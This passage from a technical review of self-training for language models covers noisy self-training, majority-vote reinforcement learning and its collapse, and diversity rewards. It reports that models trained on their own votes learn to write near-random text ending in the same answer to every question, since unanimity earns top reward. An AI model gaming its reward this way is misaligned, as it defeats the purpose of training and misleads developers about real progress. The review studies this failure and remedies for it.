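A test with story titles gives a cleaner comparison. The model listed five keywords for each title, and the original Llama turned 16 of these lists into 16 one-paragraph stories. Self-training on the highest-scoring list of 100 lowered the average number of distinct words in the stories from 766 to 704. Diverse selection with $\rho=30$ raised it to 814. The stories' average reward was 0.1609 for the original model, 0.1633 after self-training and 0.1600 with diverse selection. With $\rho=50$, the stories had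 921 distinct words but an average reward of 0.1528. The reward model that scored the stories had also selected the training responses, so its scores may be too high for all the trained models. Human readers might also judge the trade-off differently.

In summarization, the least probable candidate is not necessarily the most reworded one. If all of PEGASUS's candidates copy sentences from the source, the least probable may just copy less important sentences. A selector for summaries would have to measure new wording directly.

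A selector designed to remove one bias can create another. In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on superficial cues when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a small model on only 2,000 examples, so that it would learn mainly the cues, and used its confidence in the correct label to measure how biased each example was. They sorted the training examples into five groups by this measure and taught GPT-2 to generate new examples of a requested group. They added the new examples to the training pool and repeated the process for five rounds.

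When Wang and colleagues always asked GPT-2 for examples from the least biased group, its examples kept repeating one pattern, in which the first sentence negated the second with the word "not". The small model rated such examples as unbiased, so GPT-2 learned to associate the request with the pattern. Wang and colleagues fixed this by choosing at random between the two least biased groups. They also retrained the small model in every round so that it would stop giving the lowest bias rating to patterns it had already seen.

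They judged the increase in variety by reading the examples, but also measured accuracy on HANS, a test set that exposes reliance on shared words. A classifier trained only on the original data scored 61.2%. The complete method reached 71.7%, compared with 69.5% when it always requested the least biased group and 67.8% when it also left the small model unchanged. Randomization helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. A selector that always chose the most reworded summary could fail in the same way, by favoring whichever trick most easily produces new bigrams.

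### Adding noise during training

He and colleagues found that noise during training explains most of the benefit of self-training in translation. They also proposed adding more of it to the input, which they call noisy self-training. The model translates a clean sentence $x$ as usual, but then learns to produce the same translation $y$ from a damaged version $x'$. With $\theta^*$ for the weights that generated the translation and $\theta$ for the weights in training, the loss is

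$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim g(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x').$$

The function $g$ randomly drops, masks and shuffles words. The researchers then train the model on real translations. The starting model scored 15.6 BLEU, and the table shows the scores after each step in the first round.

| Decoding method | Noise while training on pseudo-targets | After pseudo-targets | After real translations |
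|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | None | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Sampling | Dropout | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search | None | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Beam search | Dropout | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Beam search | Input noise | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Beam search | Input noise and dropout | 16.6 | 19.3 |

With sampling and no noise, training on the pseudo-targets left the score almost unchanged, which is consistent with an expected gradient of zero. Dropout added 1.0 to 1.4 points to the final score, and input noise added 1.6 to 1.8. Beam search added at most half a point over sampling.

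Input noise changed the score by at most 0.1 points after training on pseudo-targets, and had a larger effect only after the model trained on real translations. This matters for a system like PEGASUS without human-written summaries, because it has no final step of training on real targets.

To find out why noise helps, He and colleagues trained a small network to add two integers between 0 and 99. They gave it 250 solved examples and 4,000 unsolved ones, and the input noise swapped the two numbers. They measured how much the network's answers varied between neighbouring pairs of numbers, and between swapped pairs such as 12 + 57 and 57 + 12.

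| Training method | Variation between neighbours | Difference after swapping | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Self-training | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Noisy self-training | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Noise made the network give more similar answers to similar problems. This smoothing moves a badly wrong answer towards the correct value when the answers to similar problems are nearly right. It can also spoil a good answer when those neighbouring answers are bad, and a network that gave every problem the same answer would be perfectly smooth but useless. He et al. therefore credit the improvement to smoothing followed by training on correct answers.

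After up to three rounds, noisy self-training raised the translation score from 15.6 to 21.4 with 100,000 real pairs, but only from 28.3 to 29.3 with 3.9 million. The paper also tested the method on Gigaword, a collection of short news texts with one-line summaries. The table gives the mean ROUGE scores.

| Human-written summaries | Trained on these only | With back-translation | With noisy self-training |
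|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23.5 | 25.2 | 27.0 |
| 640,000 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| 3.8 million | 30.7 | | 31.3 |

These are substantial gains when human-written summaries are scarce. But He and colleagues did not run plain self-training on Gigaword, so the results don't show how much the noise contributed. They also did not measure copying.

Input noise teaches a model to produce the same summary for several versions of an article, whereas varied targets teach it that one article can have several summaries. Like mixup on images, input noise can stop a model from fitting its own mistakes too closely. But if the target is a copied sentence, the model still learns to produce that sentence.

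Unlike other kinds of noise, paraphrasing the input might reduce copying in summarization. If a target was copied from the article, paraphrasing the article would leave the target as a rewording of it. Suppose the target is "The council closed the old bridge on Monday", and the paraphrased article has "On Monday the council shut the old crossing". Four of the target's seven bigrams are not in the paraphrased sentence. Any errors by the paraphraser would also be in the input, where they do less harm than in the target. The effect on copying is speculation, because He et al. tested paraphrased inputs only for translation. They translated the input into German and back, which worked about as well as damaging it at random.

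Their results also suggest that simple targets have advantages. When they damaged the inputs of the 100,000 real pairs and kept the human translations as targets, the final score fell to 11.3. With the model's own translations as targets for the same sentences, it rose to 16.0. They think human translations are too hard to predict from a damaged sentence, especially with so little data. Combining heavy input noise with paraphrased targets could have the same problem.

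The amount of noise also needs tuning. Moderate amounts worked best, and the only way to choose one was to try several and compare the scores on real translations. Training took 300,000 updates on pseudo-targets and 100,000 on real pairs, compared with 30,000 for the original model. These results come from 2019 models that had no pre-training. The diverse selection method of Lanchantin and colleagues also changes the training objective, and uses a much newer model, but it adds a rejected response and leaves the input unchanged.

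### Mixing in human-written examples

Writing examples by hand requires the labor that self-training is supposed to save. A developer who already has human-written examples must decide when and how often to show them to the model.

Edunov and colleagues varied how often real translations appeared among the synthetic ones. Models trained on beam-search output improved greatly when the real pairs appeared more often. This adjustment was unnecessary for models trained on sampled or noisy output, presumably because that data was already varied enough. More varied synthetic text may therefore reduce the need for human-written text.

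Timing made an even bigger difference in He and colleagues' experiments. After three rounds with paraphrased inputs, the model scored 21.8 if it trained on the pseudo-targets first and the real translations afterwards, but 18.8 if it trained on both together. Keeping only the pseudo-targets with the highest model confidence raised the score of joint training to 20.0, but made almost no difference if the model trained on the real translations last.

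Drayson and colleagues tested mixing human and synthetic text on their two language models. Even with equal amounts of each in every round, the models got worse over nine rounds if they trained on everything. Adding text from older rounds made no significant difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found that accumulating data helps, but they trained on all the accumulated data, while Drayson and colleagues limited the sample size.

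Drayson and colleagues then trained a detector to estimate the probability $q$ that a text is machine-generated. They sampled each text with a weight proportional to $(1-q)^b$, where $b$ adjusts for the detector's tendency to label too much text as synthetic. This prevented the decline. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the resulting models did better than those trained on the human text alone. Compared with training on all the text, the final perplexity was 26% lower in the most extreme case, GPT-2 with unrestricted sampling, and 1% to 7% lower in the others.

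A developer who generates the pseudo-targets already knows which texts are synthetic and doesn't need a detector for them. A detector could still be useful for the unlabelled documents, since some articles collected from the web are now machine-generated.

Mixing in human-written summaries may not be enough to prevent copying. Palen-Michel and Lignos kept them in the training data, and their self-trained models still copied more. Since the order of training mattered so much in translation, a final round on human-written summaries alone would be worth testing.

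### Direct comparisons

Most experiments compare options within one step of the loop. Ravaut and colleagues compared decoding methods with the same selector, and Drayson and colleagues compared them with no selector. The ablation by He and colleagues is more informative because it varies both decoding and noise. In their translation task, noise mattered more than the choice between beam search and sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues compared diverse selection with changes to the sampling temperature and found that, at the same reward, diverse selection gave at least as much variety. Their main comparisons don't include a model trained on the unusual responses without the rejected ones, so it's unclear how well their selector would work in ordinary self-training.

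Two comparisons include paraphrasing, but both apply it to inputs. In the translation experiments, paraphrasing the inputs worked about as well as randomly corrupting them. On a set of difficult tests, Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% with the original data, 73.3% with paraphrased training sentences and 76.4% with their method. This was not a controlled comparison, because the paraphrasing figure comes from an earlier study and their method used about 600,000 additional examples.

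None of these studies compares its method with paraphrased pseudo-targets. Such a comparison for a summarization model would require several self-training runs with the same starting point, documents and selector, and measurements of novelty, accuracy and ROUGE after each round.

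## Language models trained on their own reasoning

Errors and lost variety are easier to study separately in math problems than in summaries, because the final answer is right or wrong while the solution that leads to it can take many forms. By 2022, researchers had fine-tuned a language model on its own solutions, selected by majority vote, without any human answers. Since 2025, others have repeated this process many times with reinforcement learning. The models often become much more accurate at first. They also tend to commit to whichever answer they already gave most often, and many can no longer find some correct solutions that they could find before.

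### Majority-vote labels

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a question, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Usually the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the correct answer with the model's own most frequent answer, the majority-vote label. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that the researchers later test it on, though without seeing the answers. One update works as follows:

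1. The model generates 64 solutions to a question by sampling.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the label, even if it has less than half of the votes.
4. The program picks 32 of the solutions for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training shifts the model towards the solutions with a reward of 1, and the updated model casts the next votes.

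For the last step, the researchers mostly used GRPO, a common method that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

After training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems of mixed difficulty. It fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are pass@1, the average accuracy of a single response.

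The model became more accurate than its original votes. On problems from the AMC, an easier competition, a smaller Qwen model's responses after training were on average over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, in which a better model produces more accurate votes. On MATH-500, training on the votes worked almost as well as training on the correct answers.

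Solutions also became much shorter. On the easiest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average solution fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, the average fell from 1,751 tokens to 985 and accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. The untrained model wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems, and the researchers cut off all responses at 3,072 tokens, so it probably often rambled or failed to finish. Part of the early gain may therefore come from learning to state an answer and stop.

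### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 20% of the time. In a vote among 64 samples, the wrong answer wins about 80% of the time. With more samples it wins more often, and with 1,000 it wins almost every time.

Once it has won, every solution that reaches the wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and every correct solution gets 0. The average reward is 0.45, so the wrong solutions are 0.55 above average and all the others 0.45 below. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, the average update changes each score by the answer's probability times this difference. (This leaves out GRPO's division.) The changes are

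$$0.45\times 0.55\approx +0.25,\qquad 0.35\times(-0.45)\approx -0.16,\qquad 0.20\times(-0.45)=-0.09,$$

for the wrong answer, the right answer and the rest, treated as one group. The table shows what happens if the model repeats such updates and the wrong answer keeps winning. The last column is pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct.

| Updates | Wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) | Other answers (%) | pass@16 (%) |
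|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 54 | 28 | 17 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 82 | 11 | 8 | 83.5 |
| 10 | 91 | 5 | 4 | 54.6 |

At the start, 16 responses nearly always included the right answer, but after ten updates they lacked it almost half the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a false but popular answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an outside tool to correct it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of a single question, that training almost always ends with the answer that was most common at the start unless something actively keeps the answers varied.

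Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why wrong labels may do less harm than this suggests. On AIME 2024, the majority-vote labels were initially correct for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were scattered, with only 16.6% of its responses giving the most frequent answer. When a label is wrong, a wrong response that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0. In the 45/35 case, by contrast, the wrong label gives 80% of the responses the wrong reward.

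A model can receive mostly correct rewards and still learn the wrong answer. If the most common answer is wrong and appears in 17% of the responses, while the right one appears in 5%, then 78% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only wrong responses. The improvement on AIME 2024 more likely came from questions with correct labels, and from general skills that carried over to the other questions.

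A majority-vote label also doesn't record how close the vote was. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes voting for keeping only the winning answer, so that a 45% to 35% win produces the same label as a 95% to 1% win. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards the winner only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels that rule out some answers. This resembles the confidence thresholds in image classification and has the same weakness, since it would reject the 45/35 vote but accept a wrong answer with 90% of the votes.

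### Early gains and later collapse

Training for longer can ruin the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With the 12,000 training problems from MATH or 919 older AIME problems, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers.

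On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy instead peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell steeply, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving. Agreement among the responses rose suddenly just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the highest possible reward because every vote is unanimous.

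Giving every question the same answer is a different failure from the 45/35 case, where the model settles on one answer per question. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model also stopped varying its answers to each problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that on a small set, the model's answers to each question quickly become identical, after which all rewards are equal and the model has nothing left to learn from. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still vary, and giving the same answer to all of them eventually becomes easier than solving them.

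*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this idea mathematically. In the paper's analysis, a language model settles on a separate answer to each of $N$ questions at a rate proportional to $1/N$, while its tendency to give one shared answer grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With more questions, the shared answer therefore has more time to take over. The paper also identifies an opposing effect, in which learning on one question helps with others, so adding data does not always make collapse more likely.

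*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to voting. The timing of the decline depended more on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

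Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The simplest was to stop training early, using correct answers for 1% of the problems to find when performance peaked. Another was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which they could select without correct answers by taking those where the model's answers agreed most. Trained on these problems, the model kept improving through three passes over the data.

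The remaining remedy was to take all the labels from the original model and never update them. Training became stable, and accuracy was about as good as with continually updated labels. This is the best evidence that the feedback loop causes the collapse. Fixed labels contain mistakes too, but the model can't make them easier to match by changing its own votes. Giving the same answer to every question therefore no longer gets a high reward.

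### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

A model can become more accurate per response while solving fewer problems in several attempts. For example, a model might answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, with one wrong answer to the second question being more common than the correct one. Its average pass@1 is 35% and its average pass@16 is about 91%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Both measures are then 50%, so pass@1 has risen by 15 points and pass@16 has fallen by about 41.

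In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on AIME 2024. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, while its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two scores were now equal, so the model was always right on 5 of the 30 problems and always wrong on the other 25. A version with twice as many parameters ended at 20.0% on both measures, after starting with a pass@16 of 39.4%. The smaller model also got worse on AIME 2025, which it hadn't trained on. Its pass@16 there fell from 30.0% to 18.5%.

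Some runs lost less or improved. After the larger model trained on the full MATH training set, its pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 30.8% to 35.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, its pass@1 rose by 6.1 points while its pass@4 fell by 0.6 points. A lower pass@k can also be partly harmless on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will often pick the right option at least once in 16 attempts.

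The loss matters most for questions that the vote gets wrong, because a correct response among the samples gives later training, or a user with a checker, a chance to correct the mistake. Zhou and colleagues measured how many of the questions that the smaller model's majority answer got wrong still had at least one correct response. This share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 of TTRL on MATH-500.

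Wu, Li and Liu (2024) described similar trade-offs in *Progress or Regress?* before majority-vote reinforcement learning became common, calling them "self-improvement reversal". In their experiments, models that trained repeatedly on their own outputs scored higher on benchmarks, but their responses became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### Training with an outside checker

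An outside checker, such as a program that runs code or compares an answer with the known solution, solves the 45/35 problem directly. It rewards the 35% of responses that are correct, so training makes them more common. But reinforcement learning with such a checker often narrows the range of solutions a model finds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models across several model families and found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The trained models also failed on some problems that their base models could solve.

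This can happen even when every reward is correct. Suppose that 30% of a model's responses solve a problem by algebra, 5% solve it by geometry, and 65% are wrong. The average reward is 0.35, so both kinds of correct solution are 0.65 above average. But algebra comes up six times as often, so its score rises six times as fast (by 0.195 compared with 0.0325). Algebra's lead grows with every update, and geometry eventually starts to lose probability even though it always earns the full reward. In the theory of curated data, equally good outputs kept their relative proportions because each new model learned the selected distribution exactly, but gradient updates don't guarantee that those proportions stay the same.

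A checker also can't help a model learn from a problem the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every sampled solution is wrong, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce. The hardest problems, on which the model most needs new approaches, therefore contribute the least. The paper argues that a well-chosen sequence of training problems can overcome this limit.

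Better filtering makes repeated self-training more productive. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trained a code-writing model on its own programs, keeping only those that passed a strict test of whether they ran. The gains built up from round to round, and the model beat one trained on supplied examples on all 25 held-out tasks. When the share of accepted programs that were correct varied from 25% to 100%, the improvement was roughly proportional to the amount of correct material.

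Without an outside checker, a model can try to check its own solutions, but this doesn't always help. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much language models gain from filtering their own answers to elementary math problems. With one checking method, the relative gain was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 but −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version, whose answers got worse after filtering. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has a model use such checks to filter several candidate solutions before training on them.

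### Paraphrasing the question

Another way to challenge a majority-vote label is to ask the same question in different words. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs every question with a rephrased version that has the same answer. The model generates a group of responses to each version, and the most common answer in each group becomes the label for the other group. To earn a high reward, the model has to give the same answer to both versions.

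In the 45/35 case, suppose that rephrasing the question lowers the wrong answer's share to 20% and the right answer's to 25%, with the rest scattered. The vote on the rephrased question is then correct, so responses to the original question get the correct label. However, responses to the rephrased question get the wrong label from the original. Training on both labels pushes the model toward two different answers, which may keep it from committing to the error but doesn't cleanly correct it.

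*Self-Harmony* (2025) combines the two votes into one label instead. If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of responses that give answer $a$ to the two versions, the winner is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\,p_0(a)+p_1(a)-\frac{(p_0(a)-p_1(a))^2}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}\right].$$

The first part of the bracket is larger for answers that are common overall, and the second subtracts a penalty for answers whose share changes between the versions. In the example, pooling all the votes would select the wrong answer, which averages 32.5% against 30% for the right one. The right answer wins under this rule because its harmonic mean is higher, at 29.2% against 27.7%. On MATH-500, the rule produced more accurate labels throughout training than either TTRL or Co-rewarding's cross-labelling, and it also did better than plain voting on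 questions where the model was confident and wrong.

A second version of Co-rewarding takes the labels from a slowly changing teacher with averaged weights, as in Mean Teacher, instead of using paraphrases. A third version combines the teacher with the paraphrased questions. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH. GSM8K is a set of elementary math problems.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
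|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Plain majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Paraphrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

Plain majority voting is in effect the first version without its paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points on three of the tests and lowered it by 0.7 points on the hardest. These changes are modest compared with the gain from voting itself. The main benefit Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report is stability, since their models kept their accuracy during training where other label-free methods collapsed.

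Paraphrasing a question tests whether the model's answer is stable. An answer that depends on a particular phrasing will lose votes, but a misconception that survives rewording will pass the test. Training then pushes the responses to both versions of the question towards a single answer, without rewarding the model for reaching it in more than one way. Paraphrasing a pseudo-target changes what the model imitates but does not show whether the answer is right.

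Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 with several methods under the same settings, including TTRL and training on paraphrased questions. On AIME 2024, training on paraphrases gave a pass@1 of 13.6%, compared with 10.0% for TTRL, but its pass@16 was 25.9%, lower than TTRL's 28.0% and the untrained model's 32.4%. On MATH-500 itself, its pass@16 was 89.2%, compared with 83.2% for TTRL, so training on several wordings of a question can preserve some variety on familiar problems.

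### Rewarding novel solutions

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but gives unusual solutions more credit. After the vote, it measures how alike the solutions are by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Solutions that agree with the vote form one group and the rest another. The novelty of solution $i$ is

$$u_i=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_i+m_i\right),$$

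where $\bar{s}_i$ is its average similarity to the others in its group and $m_i$ its similarity to the closest solution in either group. The researchers rescale novelty within each group to run from 0 to 1. Solutions that agree with the vote get rewards from 0.5 to 1, and those that disagree get rewards from −1 to −0.5. Responses without a valid answer get −1.

For example, suppose three solutions agree with the vote. Two are nearly identical (similarity 0.95), and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to each. The similar pair have a novelty of about 0.14 each, and the third has 0.40. After rescaling, each of the pair gets a reward of 0.5 and the third gets 1. Even the most original solution outside the majority gets only −0.5, so it always earns less than a solution that agrees with the vote. In the 45/35 case, the right answer would still lose probability.

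EVOL-RL makes two further changes to help keep the responses varied. It adds an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from becoming too certain of each next token. It also raises the standard limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, so that rare but successful solutions can become more likely faster. The table compares the results after training on MATH-500.

| Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy (%) | Before training | TTRL | EVOL-RL without novelty | EVOL-RL |
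|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 67.4 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, pass@16 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 43.2 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 41.9 |

The complete method raised both pass@1 and pass@16 above the untrained model's scores on all three tests, so training a model on its own samples doesn't have to narrow the range of its answers. Without the novelty reward, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell to 27.0%, below the untrained model's score. The novelty reward mattered less when the model trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Removing it lowered pass@16 on those problems from 40.9% to 35.6%, while removing only the entropy bonus lowered pass@16 to 31.4% and left pass@1 unchanged from before training.

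The variety seems to be at least partly real. Among questions with a wrong majority answer, the share with at least one correct response rose from 45.3% to 55.5% between steps 40 and 105, while it fell under TTRL. The researchers also had a large language model compare pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. It judged that the two solutions used different mathematical approaches in 11.1% of pairs before training and 22.2% afterwards, though with only 25 and 51 pairs.

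Rewarding variety helped even when every label was correct, so it solves a different problem from the one a reliable checker solves. Adding all three parts of EVOL-RL to ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 by 8.5 and 7.1 points.

Hwang and Hwang tested a simpler bonus based only on final answers. If $N$ of the $G$ responses to a question give a certain answer, each of them receives an extra reward of $-c\log(N/G)$, which is larger for rare answers. With eight responses, a model close to collapse typically gives the leading answer seven times and another answer once. The odd one out earns more than the others only if

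$$c\log 8>1+c\log\tfrac{8}{7},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\frac{1}{\log 7}\approx 0.51.$$

They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, half of which they had chosen because the model's initial majority answer was wrong. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had settled on a single answer for 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. With $c=0.6$, it had done so for less than 2%. The same coefficient failed when they added the bonus after GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Adding it at that point changes the bonus's strength relative to the reward.

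| Accuracy (%) | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response (pass@1) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a scoring model | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The bonus prevented collapse but eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. For a user who generates 32 responses and has a separate model choose one, the untrained model was still the best of the three. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their simplified model, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is the most common. In the 45/35 case, such a bonus can keep the right answer available, but another method has to select it.

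The difference in pass@1 between this bonus and EVOL-RL may arise because EVOL-RL mainly encourages different routes to the winning answer, whereas Hwang and Hwang's bonus encourages different answers, most of which are wrong. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the problems also differed and were selected in a way that was unfavorable to voting. An earlier method, *DIVE* (2025), applies diversity to repeated preference training. It starts with a model fine-tuned on supplied solutions and trains it over several rounds with DPO on its own better and worse responses.

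### Self-distillation in 2026

Self-distillation, another form of self-training, has become popular for reasoning. The teacher is often a copy of the model that is also given a worked solution, as in the method of Sick and colleagues. Self-distillation doesn't use a vote, so the 45/35 failure doesn't arise in the same way, but the student can learn habits that make sense only for a teacher that has the solution.

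*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a teacher with rich information rarely expresses doubt in its reasoning, and that students trained on it pick up this habit. The students' solutions were shorter and worked on the kinds of problem they had practised, but on unfamiliar problems the students were less likely to notice a mistake and change course. Performance fell by up to 40% in experiments with two Qwen3 models, a distilled version of DeepSeek and Olmo3-7B-Instruct. This can happen even when the teacher's text is correct, just as an accurate copied summary can teach a model to copy.

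*Beyond Imitation* (2026) directly measured the variety of Qwen3-4B's responses on four science subjects and software tool use. A self-distillation method called SDPO generally produced more similar responses than GRPO did, with a smaller share of distinct word pairs. A variant that adds reflection and applies distillation only to parts of each response kept more distinct word pairs on all five tasks.

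Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled programs from a model and fine-tuned it on them without checking whether they worked. This improved scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for six models from three families. The programs were still mildly selected at every token, because the researchers chose a particular sampling temperature and excluded unlikely tokens. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that training on unselected outputs changes nothing on average. The sampling settings could improve code by removing improbable tokens that would break a program, while leaving the model a choice wherever several tokens are likely.
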